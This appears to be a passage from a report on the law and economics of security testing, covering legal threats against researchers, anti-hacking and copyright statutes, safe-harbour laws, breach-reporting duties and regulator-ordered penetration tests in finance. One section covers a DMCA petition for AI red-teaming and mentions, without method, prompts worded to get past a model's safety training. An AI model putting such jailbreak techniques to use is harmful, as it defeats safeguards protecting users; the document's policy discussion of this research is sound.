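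The court case depended partly on how he had obtained the database password. He said he had opened the program file in a text editor and found the password in plain text, while the prosecutor alleged that he had decompiled the program, turning it back into readable code. In June 2023 the court rejected the case because Modern Solution had failed to protect the password, but in January 2024 a court fined him €3,000. Modern Solution's own notice about the breach had called him an "ethical hacker". His customer could let him examine the program on its own computers, but it could hardly give permission on behalf of every other business whose data was in the supplier's database.

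In Poland, the company that sued, the train manufacturer Newag, was a commercial rival of the testers' client, SPS Mieczkowski. SPS, an independent railway workshop, could not start some trains after servicing them, so it hired the security group Dragon Sector to find out why. Dragon Sector concluded that Newag had put locks in the software that could disable a train after a long period out of use, after a change of parts or in particular locations. One train had a lock set to a date in November 2021. If this is right, the flaw was deliberate, and Newag was the company least likely to agree to a test for it.

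Newag denied the findings, called them slander by competitors, and alleged that the workshop was trying to avoid contractual penalties of up to $500,000 for late work. Dragon Sector presented its findings at a hacker conference in December 2023. Newag sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition in June 2024, and again for defamation and unfair competition in September. Both cases were still running in May 2025. A Polish civic group, Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, classed them as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits brought mainly to silence critics. The workshop had a financial motive for blaming Newag, but an independent engineer could check the claim by examining the same software, without trusting either company.

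Testers can reduce this kind of risk by asking who else owns, guards or supplies the thing they are about to attack.

### Motives, publicity and retreat

*Research Threats* also describes shorter disputes at public or regulated bodies and one of their suppliers.

| Organisation | What the tester had found | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First State Super, a pension fund, 2011 | A direct object reference flaw, like the one in the hospital portal | Reported the finder to the police and threatened further action | The fund withdrew its threat after bad publicity |
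| Unnamed supplier of nuclear plant equipment, 2012 | Weaknesses in plant control systems | Threatened to sue, although plant officials had approved the talk | The talk did not go ahead |
| Chase, a bank, 2016 | A way to create unlimited reward points | Discussed it with the finder, then cancelled his credit card and a relative's | The finder published the story in 2020 |
| BKK, Budapest's transit authority, 2017 | Ticket prices that a buyer could alter, and the administrator password "adminadmin" | Police arrested the 18-year-old finder, and a contractor accused him of illegal hacking | Some 500 people held a protest |
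| State of Missouri, 2021 | A website that exposed teachers' personal data | Officials accused the newspaper reporter who found it of hacking | The prosecutor dropped the matter after four months |

Several organisations attacked the finder's motives. Missouri's governor suggested that the newspaper wanted to embarrass the state and sell headlines, although it had held back its story until the state could protect the data. FreeHour, a Maltese company that makes a timetable app for students, had more reason to be suspicious. In October 2022 four computer science students emailed the company about flaws in the app, said they would publish after 90 days, and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. FreeHour said its lawyers advised it to report the email to the police as a potential threat. Police raided the homes of three of the students and strip-searched them.

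An email from strangers that mentions money and a deadline can look like extortion to a company that has never received a vulnerability report, though security specialists consider a 90-day deadline fairly ordinary in coordinated disclosure. With a vulnerability disclosure policy, both sides would have known what to expect. FreeHour's chief executive later said that staff were being trained in security and that the company was willing to work with the students.

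Even experienced companies can appear to threaten researchers. In May 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched flaws in Windows, along with code showing how to exploit them. In a public statement, Microsoft objected that the researcher had not followed its coordinated disclosure process, and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement against people who facilitate cybercrime. Many security specialists took this as a threat to the researcher. Microsoft then clarified that it did not intend to take legal action solely over legitimate security research.

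Microsoft had a strong case on the substance, since working attack code helps criminals and most Windows users can't do much until the company releases a fix. But its clarification depends on what it considers "legitimate", which may do little to reassure a researcher who has just ignored its disclosure process.

Many of these organisations eventually backed down, often after public criticism. Some also drew far more attention to the flaw than the tester could have alone. A conference talk about Boston's fare cards would have interested a few hundred specialists, but within days of the lawsuit, journalists from around the world were asking whether the MBTA's security was adequate. The MBTA tried to reduce D in the earlier inequality, the damage from a finding becoming known, and almost certainly increased it.

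Suppression sometimes works, but the successful attempts are the hardest to find. In 2010 two researchers withdrew a talk on attacks against high-speed trading systems after a client in the financial industry asked them to. The client had no need for a court order because they feared losing its business, and they never gave the talk elsewhere. If the client had asked before they announced the talk, outsiders would probably never have heard about it.

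An organisation can seriously harm a tester even if it later backs down. DeMercurio and Wynn waited more than six years for their settlement, and the German programmer lost the use of all his work equipment long before any court fined him. A tester deciding whether to report a flaw has to consider this harm as well as the chance of losing in court.

### How common are these disputes?

*Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents as of its 6 July 2026 update. Many of the older entries come from a list Brian Martin began at attrition.org, according to *disclose.io/threats*, a blog post about the archive. Volunteers add cases and link them to news reports, court filings or statements where they can. The descriptions openly favour the researchers, so they are more reliable on dates and events than on who was at fault.

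The total is also rough. The Missouri dispute has two entries, and another concerns web addresses that contained the name of the chip designer Arm. The archive has eight entries dated 2015 and two dated 2024, which could mean that organisations have become more tolerant or just that volunteers have recorded fewer cases.

A larger problem is that the archive includes only cases that became public. The blog post acknowledges that researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, or a settlement promising not to criticise the company, cannot tell anyone what happened. It still recommends that researchers search the archive before reporting a flaw to an unfamiliar organisation, and suggests that the absence of an entry is informative. But that absence is weak evidence, because an organisation that silences every researcher with a confidential settlement would have no entry either.

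A survey can reach some of the people whose disputes never made the news. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. Doe and Whittaker are both journalists, and Dissent Doe is the pseudonym of the writer of DataBreaches.net. They advertised the survey on their websites and on social media and let anyone respond, so people who had received threats may have been more likely to take part.

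About half of the respondents, including 52% of the researchers, had received at least one legal threat. The survey also gives a figure of 69%, which appears to be the share among the 86 people who had received any kind of threat, including from criminals. Of the people who had received a legal threat, 79% had received a call, email or other indirect threat and 69% a formal letter or demand, but only 8%, or about five people, said someone had filed a lawsuit.

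Of those who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Those who gave way often did so because their employer did not want to risk a lawsuit, or because they had no lawyer or employer to support them. Threats also affected people who never received one. Across the whole sample, 44% said that fear of threats had influenced their research or reporting, and some had dropped a story or a line of research. An organisation therefore may not need to threaten many testers to discourage others.

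These figures count researchers who have ever been threatened, so they don't measure how often a report leads to a threat. Most of the researchers had worked in the field for at least seven years. A researcher who reported 20 flaws a year for seven years and received a single threat would count as threatened, although 139 of her 140 reports led to no threat. A student who received a lawyer's letter after a first and only report would count the same way. The survey would also tend to miss anyone who gave up security research after a threat.

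To calculate how often organisations try to stop testers, someone would have to follow a large set of reports from the day testers sent them and record every response, including thanks, silence and confidential settlements. Ordinary cooperation rarely makes the news. The four teenagers' friendly dealings with the MBTA were reported partly because the MBTA had sued the students who came before them.

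## What does the law let an organisation forbid, and what must it disclose?

The organisations in these disputes relied on different laws. The MBTA used the American anti-hacking statute, Volkswagen used the English law of confidence, and Newag sued over copyright, unfair competition and defamation. Each law covers a different stage of a test, such as getting into a computer, breaking a digital lock or publishing the result, so a tester who is safe under one can still be liable under another.

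### Getting into a computer

The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Federal prosecutors can bring charges. A company can also sue, but usually only if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year. The second judge in Boston thought the MBTA had not shown such a loss. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts towards the $5,000, so a company that pays a forensic firm to look into a stranger's test may reach that sum within days.

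For years, prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who used a computer in a way its owner had prohibited was exceeding their authorisation. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the statute, because liability depends on whether a person may enter a particular part of a computer, not on why they do so. The majority warned that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

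In a footnote, the court left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate, or whether a contract or a written policy can too. The answer matters a great deal to the patient who changed 48213 to 48214. The hospital's server gave that record to anyone who had logged in, so if only a technical barrier counts, the gate was open. The hospital would reply that no patient could think she was allowed to read a stranger's file. Andrew Auernheimer went to prison in 2013 after he and another man collected about 114,000 email addresses from AT&T by running through numbers in a web address. An appeals court threw out his conviction a year later because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether he had committed a crime.

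Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is simpler and harsher. A person commits the basic offence by using a computer to try to access a program or data that they know they have no authority to access. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, but a tester who recklessly crashes a system risks a much longer one. Prosecutors do not have to prove any loss or bad motive, and the Act has no public-interest defence. In 2005 a London court fined Daniel Cuthbert £400. Cuthbert, a security consultant, had tried a suspicious web address on a charity's donation site because he feared that the site was fake.

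The British Act gives companies no right to claim damages. A company has to persuade the police and prosecutors to act, or find another law to sue under, as Volkswagen did.

### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998, generally makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure" that controls access to a copyrighted work (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). Congress wanted to protect films and music from digital copying. But software is also copyrighted and often encrypted, so the section can also apply to someone who breaks the encryption to inspect the program inside a car or a door lock. According to *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a guide by the law firm Tucker Law, the prohibition can apply even when the person infringes no copyright afterwards. Anyone injured by the circumvention can sue,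 and a court can award up to $2,500 for each act without proof of loss. Prosecutors can charge only people who act wilfully and for financial gain.

The statute permanently exempts security testing, but only with permission from the computer's owner. Uninvited testers depend on a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, which dates from 2015. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device or have permission from the system's owner or operator, must be looking solely for security flaws, and must take care to avoid harm. A researcher can therefore buy a router and break the lock on its software, but cannot do the same to a hospital's server without permission. Tucker Law adds that such exemptions do not excuse a breach of contract or unauthorised access, and do not necessarily allow anyone to distribute the tools for breaking a lock.

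These exemptions last three years, and researchers have to ask for them again each time. In August 2026, Michael Specter, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who tests voting machines, smartphones and home routers, asked the Copyright Office to renew the exemption for security research. He told the Office that researchers still receive legal threats and that risk under the DMCA remains a concern (Specter, *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026)). He will probably succeed. In October 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, the Office said that its head, the Register of Copyrights, intended to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had met "meaningful opposition" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)). The renewed exemptions would run from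 October 2027 to October 2030.

### The petition for AI red-teaming

The security exemption covers only part of AI testing. A chatbot that can be tricked into revealing another patient's letters has a security flaw. Giving worse advice to patients with foreign names is also a flaw in the broad sense that Longpre and colleagues use, but a copyright official might not call it a security flaw. In the 2024 round, a petition therefore asked for a separate exemption for what IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) calls "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. It would have let researchers break access locks to look for bias, harmful outputs and similar problems. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, campaigned for it, and the Justice Department supported the idea of protecting research on bias.

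The Librarian of Congress, who decides on the Register's advice, refused the petition in October 2024. One reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers from this work, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The other was that much of the work did not appear to break section 1201. Someone who words a question to get past a model's safety training is using the system through an account the company gave them. The safety training limits what the model will write, but does not control access to a copyrighted work. The Register also thought that many of the researchers' troubles came from the companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

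The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common techniques do not violate section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Office did so in its final rule. A researcher who receives a threatening letter about section 1201 can now quote the Office in reply, but a court could disagree with the Office, and the letter might instead cite the terms of service or the CFAA.

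The demand for evidence is hard for researchers to meet, because someone who drops a project on a lawyer's advice has no lawsuit to show and may not want to tell a government office about the project. Yet the Office had little reason to create an exemption from a rule that it thought mostly did not apply. The stronger complaint is that no other authority offered protection. About a year later, HackerOne (2025) told the White House science office that "no action has yet been taken" to protect broader research on AI trustworthiness, and asked it to lead an effort across government.

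The current round offers another chance to get a new exemption for AI research, but the process is slow. The Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, and an AI research exemption would have to fall within one of them. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Anyone who wanted an AI exemption and did not petition by 24 August 2026 will have to wait for the next round, whose exemptions would start in late 2030.

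### Contracts, defamation and what researchers fear

A company's terms of service may forbid users to probe for flaws, collect data with a script, open an account under a false name or publish test results. Breaking these terms is normally not a crime, but the company can close the account, sue for its losses or ask a court to order the user to stop. After *Van Buren*, contract law became more important for companies that could no longer count on the CFAA. LinkedIn spent years trying to stop a firm called hiQ from copying its members' public profiles. In 2022 an appeals court held that collecting data from public pages probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended with a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ.

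Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. American courts often refuse to enforce terms behind an easily missed link at the bottom of a page, but a patient who ticks a box to accept the terms when she registers will find it hard to argue that she never agreed. A company that wants damages also has to show what it lost. For software that people run themselves, European Union law voids any contract term that stops a lawful user from observing, studying or testing how the program works. This rule gives little help to someone testing a chatbot or a portal, because the program runs on the company's server.

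Defamation law applies only once a tester tells someone else about the flaw. The company has to show that the statement harmed its reputation and, in England, that it caused serious financial loss. A researcher in England who relies on the truth of the statement has to prove it, whereas in American cases of public concern the company has to prove that the statement was false. English law gives special protection to peer-reviewed articles in academic journals, unless the author acted with malice. Public authorities in both countries generally cannot sue for defamation, so a public hospital could not sue the patient who found the portal flaw, but the company that built the portal could. The company would have a better case if she wrote that "every patient's record" was exposed after checking only one.

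Contract law is also researchers' biggest worry, according to a study that Sunoo Park of New York University and Daniel Thomas of the University of Strathclyde presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had dealt with legal risk, and eight lawyers and other professionals who support such researchers. The interviews took 54 hours, ran from November 2024 to January 2026, and covered 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by disclose.io, which also keeps the archive of legal threats.

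In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants named contract law as a source of risk far more often than anything else. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Fraud can be a concern because some researchers give websites false information, for example by inventing several people to see which advertisements each one receives. Some participants still had worries about the DMCA despite its exemption.

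Some researchers abandoned projects, withdrew talks or avoided whole subjects. Others found flaws and kept them to themselves, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. This may be the most dangerous response, since the flaw stays unfixed and the researcher's notes become worth stealing. Three participants said that strangers had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpile and their silence. One of them reported turning the money down but admitted having considered it.

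Legal help made a large difference. One lawyer said that companies often withdrew a threat once the researcher had a lawyer. University lawyers were less reliable because they work for the university, and researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Similarly, in Doe and Whittaker's survey, those who backed down included people without the backing of a lawyer or an employer.

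The study is good evidence of how legal risk changes a researcher's decisions, but it does not measure how often this happens. Pisaniello and colleagues describe the analysis as qualitative and warn that their data are "not comparable in a quantitative sense". Researchers qualified for interview only if they had already encountered legal risk, which excluded those who had never thought about it. *Above the Parapets* describes stockpiling as happening "at scale", but interviews with 36 people cannot establish that. The ranking of laws has a similar limit. Nearly every website has terms of service and few researchers study encrypted car software, so contract law would come up most often even if companies rarely sued over it.

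### Promises not to prosecute

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research resembles the one in the DMCA exemption. The person must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it does not qualify.

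The policy would probably protect the patient who opened one record and reported it, at least from federal charges. It could not stop the hospital from suing her, because Congress gave victims their own right to sue under the CFAA and the department controls only its own cases. It does not bind state prosecutors either, and a county pursued the two testers in Iowa. A later attorney general could also withdraw it. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers doubted whether recent improvements would last, since many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it may not protect a researcher looking for bias in an AI model.

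Belgium and Portugal have put the protection into law. Belgium's safe harbour dates from February 2023 and does not require the organisation's consent. A finder must not intend harm and must do no more than is necessary to show that the flaw exists. They must alert both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. They may publish only if the centre agrees, which takes the decision away from an embarrassed organisation but lets a cautious official keep a flaw secret. Finders still need written permission before testing some sensitive systems, such as those of the intelligence services.

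Portugal followed in December 2025. Its law does not protect anyone who seeks a financial reward beyond their normal professional pay, and it forbids phishing, stealing passwords and overloading a system. The finder must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data within ten days of the repair. The patient could meet the conditions in either country if she immediately reported what she found. A red team that wanted to trick a nurse into giving up a password would still need a contract. Neither law protects a finder from a lawsuit in an American court, which matters when the system's owner is American.

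Britain has been moving in the same direction more slowly. Computer Weekly's timeline of the campaign to reform the Computer Misuse Act begins in January 2020. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for people who find and report flaws, provided they follow certain safeguards (Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025)). In February 2026 an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, was still asking Parliament to make the government review whether such a defence was needed (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)). The King's Speech in May included reform in a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents the reformers, welcomed "a genuine turning point", but said it would judge the bill by whether it contained a workable defence (CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*).

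A week later, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop on noticing a flaw, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and they would have to do the work in person. About 300 people hold that accreditation, some 0.4% of the country's security workforce.

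On this account, the patient would have no defence, and neither would most bug bounty hunters or academics. An accredited expert might lose the defence by delegating the scan to a junior colleague or perhaps to an AI agent. The duty to stop is the oddest part of the plan, because system owners usually want proof before they act on a report. The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The risk is real, because an intruder can claim to have been testing the system. But the Belgian and Portuguese conditions address much of that risk by requiring a prompt report, which a criminal is unlikely to make.

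The Record's sources were anonymous, and the Home Office told it that the proposal was still being refined, so the final text may be more generous to testers. Until Parliament changes the 1990 Act, people in Britain who test systems without permission rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. A senior police officer told one researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Industry groups replied that nobody can buy insurance or instruct staff on the basis of that assurance.

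### What an organisation has to report

An organisation that can forbid a test may still have to report what goes wrong without one. Three sets of rules are especially relevant.

| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | An attacker is exploiting a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | A national response team, the EU's cybersecurity agency and affected users |
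| NIS2, an EU directive of 2022 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | A significant incident | 24 hours after the organisation becomes aware | A national authority or response team, and sometimes customers |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules of 2023 | Companies with publicly traded shares | An incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | The public |

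The Cyber Resilience Act is the newest of these. *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's bulletin, listed the Act's September start date among the year's main deadlines. After the first warning, the maker has to send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The Act covers an internet-connected lock but not an insulin pump, because medical devices have their own rules. A hospital in the EU would report a serious attack on its portal under NIS2.

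None of these duties applies to a flaw, however serious, that only a well-meaning tester has found. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw, and the other two sets of rules apply only after an incident. Data protection law creates an exception. If a patient proves the portal flaw by opening a stranger's file, that is unauthorised access to personal data, and a European hospital may have to notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours unless harm is unlikely. A hired tester avoids this by using two dummy accounts, which gives the hospital another reason to arrange a test before an outsider tries the portal.

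Leaving unexploited flaws out of reporting duties is sensible. A central list of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and criminals, and having to report flaws would discourage testing. With D at £3 million, the test was worth £0.3 million to the portal company, less than its £0.5 million fee. If the company had to report every flaw that testers found, and this raised D by £1 million, the test would be worth nothing. A duty to report incidents can instead encourage testing, even if the law doesn't mention tests. Suppose the company had to report attacks, and the publicity raised its loss from an attack from £30 million to £35 million. The value of the test would double from £0.3 million to £0.6 million, and the company would buy it.

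The effect depends on the company noticing the attack. The two European deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of the problem, which may take months if it keeps no logs. The American deadline starts only when the company has decided that the incident matters to investors. The SEC requires it to decide without unreasonable delay, but what counts as unreasonable is open to dispute.

Old test reports can also cause trouble after an incident becomes public. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major breach, partly because the company's public description of its security did not match what its staff had written internally. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, but for two years the engineers' candid warnings had served as evidence against the company. NIS2 tries to reduce fear of legal consequences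 by providing that the mere act of notifying an incident does not increase an organisation's liability, but this protection does not cover old test reports.

Duties to look for flaws are newer and vaguer. The SEC requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks, including whether they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. NIS2 requires organisations to have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest, requiring makers from 11 December 2027 to test their products regularly, repair flaws without delay and publish information about those they have repaired. A maker that breaks the Act's main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

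Even then, the Act will not generally require the maker to let an outsider attack the finished product. The maker could do much of its regular testing with its own staff and an automated scanner, which might well miss a flaw as simple as the one in the hospital's portal.

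## What happens when a regulator orders the test?

Some financial regulators order firms to let outsiders attack their systems. A firm that cannot refuse the test can still bargain over who runs it, what the testers may attack and who reads the report. Regulators usually publish a draft rule and invite comments, so firms often have to make these arguments in public.

### Clearing houses and the 2016 American rule

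In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, proposed setting minimum frequencies for clearing houses' system tests and reserving some of the tests for outside contractors. Clearing houses already had to test their systems regularly, but they could use either contractors or employees who had not built or run the system being tested. In *System Safeguards Testing Requirements* (2016), a companion rule for exchanges and trade databases, the CFTC argued that outside testers would make the results, and the information reaching the regulator, more objective and reliable.

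Seven organisations sent substantive comments on the clearing-house proposal. The preamble to the final rule, CFTC (2016), discusses their objections and explains which ones the regulator accepted. The law firm Steptoe compared the proposal with the final rule and noted that the final rule set lower minimum testing frequencies and looser requirements for outside contractors.

| Requirement | Proposal, December 2015 | Final rule, September 2016 |
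|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability tests | Every quarter, with outsiders doing at least two a year | Every quarter, by outsiders or independent employees |
| Penetration test from outside the system | Every year, by outsiders | Unchanged |
| Penetration test from inside the system | Every year, by outsiders or independent employees | Unchanged |
| Tests of key safeguards | Every two years, by outsiders | Every three years, by outsiders |
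| Tests of other safeguards | Every two years | As often as the firm's own risk analysis indicates |
| Scope | Whatever is necessary to find any vulnerability that could let an intruder do harm | Whatever the firm's own risk and threat analyses indicate is necessary |

Firms objected most to having outsiders run the vulnerability tests, which combine reconnaissance with automated scanning for weaknesses. CME and ICE, two of the largest exchange and clearing groups, and the much smaller Minneapolis Grain Exchange (MGEX) argued that giving outsiders access to critical systems and sensitive information is risky. MGEX added that a contractor holding large amounts of information about the industry might be more exposed to attack than the firms themselves. Several firms also complained about the cost. The CFTC dropped the requirement to use outsiders for these tests, but it refused MGEX's request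 to let the people who built or ran a system test it.

Yet the regulator kept the annual outside penetration test, with some industry support. ICE and CME agreed that it should happen every year, and the Options Clearing Corporation generally supported using outsiders for it, possibly because an external penetration tester starts with little more access than a real attacker, so the firm has less to hand over. The test was also not new, because the regulator considered that its existing rule already required one. The firms seem to have objected more to new obligations than to outsiders.

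It is hard to tell how large the cost would have been. CME estimated $7.2 million over two years, but this covered its exchanges as well as its clearing house. NGX, a smaller clearing house, said that quarterly vulnerability tests would cost over $100,000 a year more than annual ones. The CFTC replied that its rules already directed firms to follow industry standards, which called for quarterly tests.

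CME and the Options Clearing Corporation said that the cost of testing every safeguard at least once every two years outweighed the benefit, although the Options Clearing Corporation accepted that interval for key safeguards. CME suggested three years instead, and the regulator agreed. But the regulator's own survey in February 2015 had found that most clearing houses already tested their safeguards at least once a year. Firms may have objected because outsiders would have to do part of the testing, or because a requirement would stop them from cutting back in a bad year.

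ICE also objected to authenticated scanning, in which the scanner logs in as a user. It said this would take longer, require a new login on each system, and produce so many findings that important ones might be obscured. The regulator removed the explicit requirement and left the matter to industry standards. Too many trivial findings can waste engineers' time, but a scanner that never logs in cannot find a flaw behind the login page, like the one in the hospital portal.

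The most important change was probably to the scope. CME and Nadex, a small derivatives exchange, said that a duty to look for "any vulnerability" was too broad, and the CFTC agreed. Under the final rule, a firm's own analysis of its risks largely determines what it tests, although the firm must take account of outside warnings that are reasonably available. This saves effort on unimportant systems, but a risk the firm has overlooked may go untested.

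The firms lost some arguments too. CME and Nadex wanted a safe harbour for clearing houses that tried in good faith to comply, but the regulator refused, saying it did not intend to hold firms strictly liable for every attack. Nadex asked whether directors could read a summary instead of the technical reports, and the regulator said a summary alone was not enough. A firm may leave a flaw unfixed after a test reveals it, but it must record the flaw, the risk and its decision in documents that the regulator can request. This requirement prevents firms from reporting test findings only aloud, as lawyers often do with bad news after a breach.

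### The finance industry's own framework

By 2018 large banks faced demands for tests from regulators in several countries. In March that year the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) and its regional partners published *A Framework for the Regulatory use of Penetration Testing in the Financial Services Industry* (2018), which proposed that firms lead the tests. Regulators would help choose the threats, comment on the scope and check that the testers were qualified. The firm would then run the test, and could use its own staff as the attackers if they held recognised qualifications. Several regulators could rely on one test of a shared system, so the firm would not have to repeat it for each regulator.

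Regulators would normally receive only summaries of the results and of the firm's response. The most detailed version would stay on the firm's premises, where regulators could have "reasonable access" to review it. GFMA reasoned that there should be as few copies as possible because a detailed report would show an attacker how to attack the firm.

This is a serious argument, because a regulator that collects such reports from every large bank becomes an attractive target. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American banking regulator, disclosed that intruders had accessed officials' emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. But a summary is the firm's own account of how it did, and a supervisor who wants to know whether three banks share a weakness would have to visit each one and take notes. Letting the supervisor read everything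 but keep only what it needs would address most of the security concern.

GFMA also allowed testers to run riskier attacks out of hours or on a copy of the system with the same settings. That protects customers from an outage, but the bank learns less about how its staff would respond on an ordinary working day.

### How a threat-led test runs

European regulators chose a more demanding model. The Bank of England launched CBEST, its scheme of threat-led tests, in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that national authorities could adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires such tests, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely follows TIBER-EU, sets out the detailed rules. They apply to the most important banks, to clearing houses, and to the largest insurers, trading venues and payment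 firms, although an authority can excuse a firm if its size or risks don't justify a test.

Suppose a bank is notified on 1 January 2027 that it must have a test. By 1 April it submits a project plan, a code name and the name of the employee who will lead the small control team. The members of this team are normally the only staff below board level who know about the test. By 1 July the bank's board has approved a list of the critical functions, such as making payments, that the testers will attack. The authority must also approve the list.

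An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks finding out who might attack the bank and how. It looks for exposed systems and for information about staff that a criminal could use. The head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals, and only one of them may be based on an imagined future threat. If the bank uses outside testers, their team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other members with at least two years each.

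The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on the bank's live systems. The testers try to reach agreed targets, known as flags, such as gaining the ability to change the account number on a payment. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a staff login. Without this help, a team that spent ten weeks failing to break in would learn nothing about the bank's internal defences, which a patient criminal might eventually reach. The control team can suspend the test if it risks disrupting an important service.

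Keeping the attack secret from the defenders is difficult. Testers often send phishing emails through ordinary cloud services, and they have to register with those services as legitimate testers. A good defence team reports the emails to the cloud company, and if the company doesn't shut down the sender, the defenders may guess that they are facing a test. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, described this problem in AFME's *DORA* (2024), its response to the draft rules. It expected banks to detect testers more often as their defences improve.

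When the attack ends, the testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks, the defenders write theirs and the two sides replay the attack. They must also do "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together, for instance to try a route that the testers never reached. Once the authority has confirmed that the reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the cause of each problem, name who will fix it and explain the risk of not fixing it. Even if nobody waits for an approval, the bank finishes around the end of February 2028, about 14 months after it started.

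### What European firms asked for

The European supervisory authorities consulted on a draft of these rules before publishing their final report in July 2024. AFME and the futures industry association FIA both supported the general approach but asked for many changes. Several passages in their responses are almost identical, so the responses reflect a coordinated position more than two independent judgements.

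| Request | Result in the 2025 regulation |
|---|---|
| Use findings for learning, not enforcement | Partly met: the preamble calls the test a learning experience, but supervisors receive the repair plan |
| Let the largest banks use their own testers | Not met |
| Ease the rules on internal testers at other firms | Partly met: they need one year's employment instead of two |
| State a preference for a narrow, deep test | Not met, although the firm still proposes the scope |
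| Allow an attack phase shorter than 12 weeks | Not met |
| Make purple teaming optional | Not met |
| Avoid repeat tests of systems that a group shares | Largely met: authorities must prefer a joint test if it saves resources without weakening the test |
| Raise the size at which payment firms are included | Met: from €120 billion of payments a year to €150 billion |
| Submit the summary and repair plan together | Met: both have the same deadline |

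AFME mainly emphasised learning, arguing that firms would embrace tests in "the most open and challenging way" if supervisors did not use the findings for enforcement, and would become defensive if they did. The argument is plausible because the firm makes many of the choices in a test. A bank that fears the consequences of a bad result cannot avoid the test under DORA, but it can propose a well-defended function as the target or choose a scenario that it expects to survive.

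On the other hand, if supervisors promised never to act on findings, they would lose their main means of getting them repaired. A bank that learned in 2027 that anyone could alter its payments, and had done nothing by 2030, would have little claim to leniency. The European Commission took a middle course in its regulation. The preamble strongly encourages authorities to consider keeping test managers away from supervising the same firm during the test. Afterwards, the managers are supposed to work closely with the firm's supervisors on the summary and the repair plan. Nothing in the regulation's articles stops a supervisor from using a finding in enforcement. A clearer rule might protect findings that a bank repairs on time and allow penalties for those it neglects.

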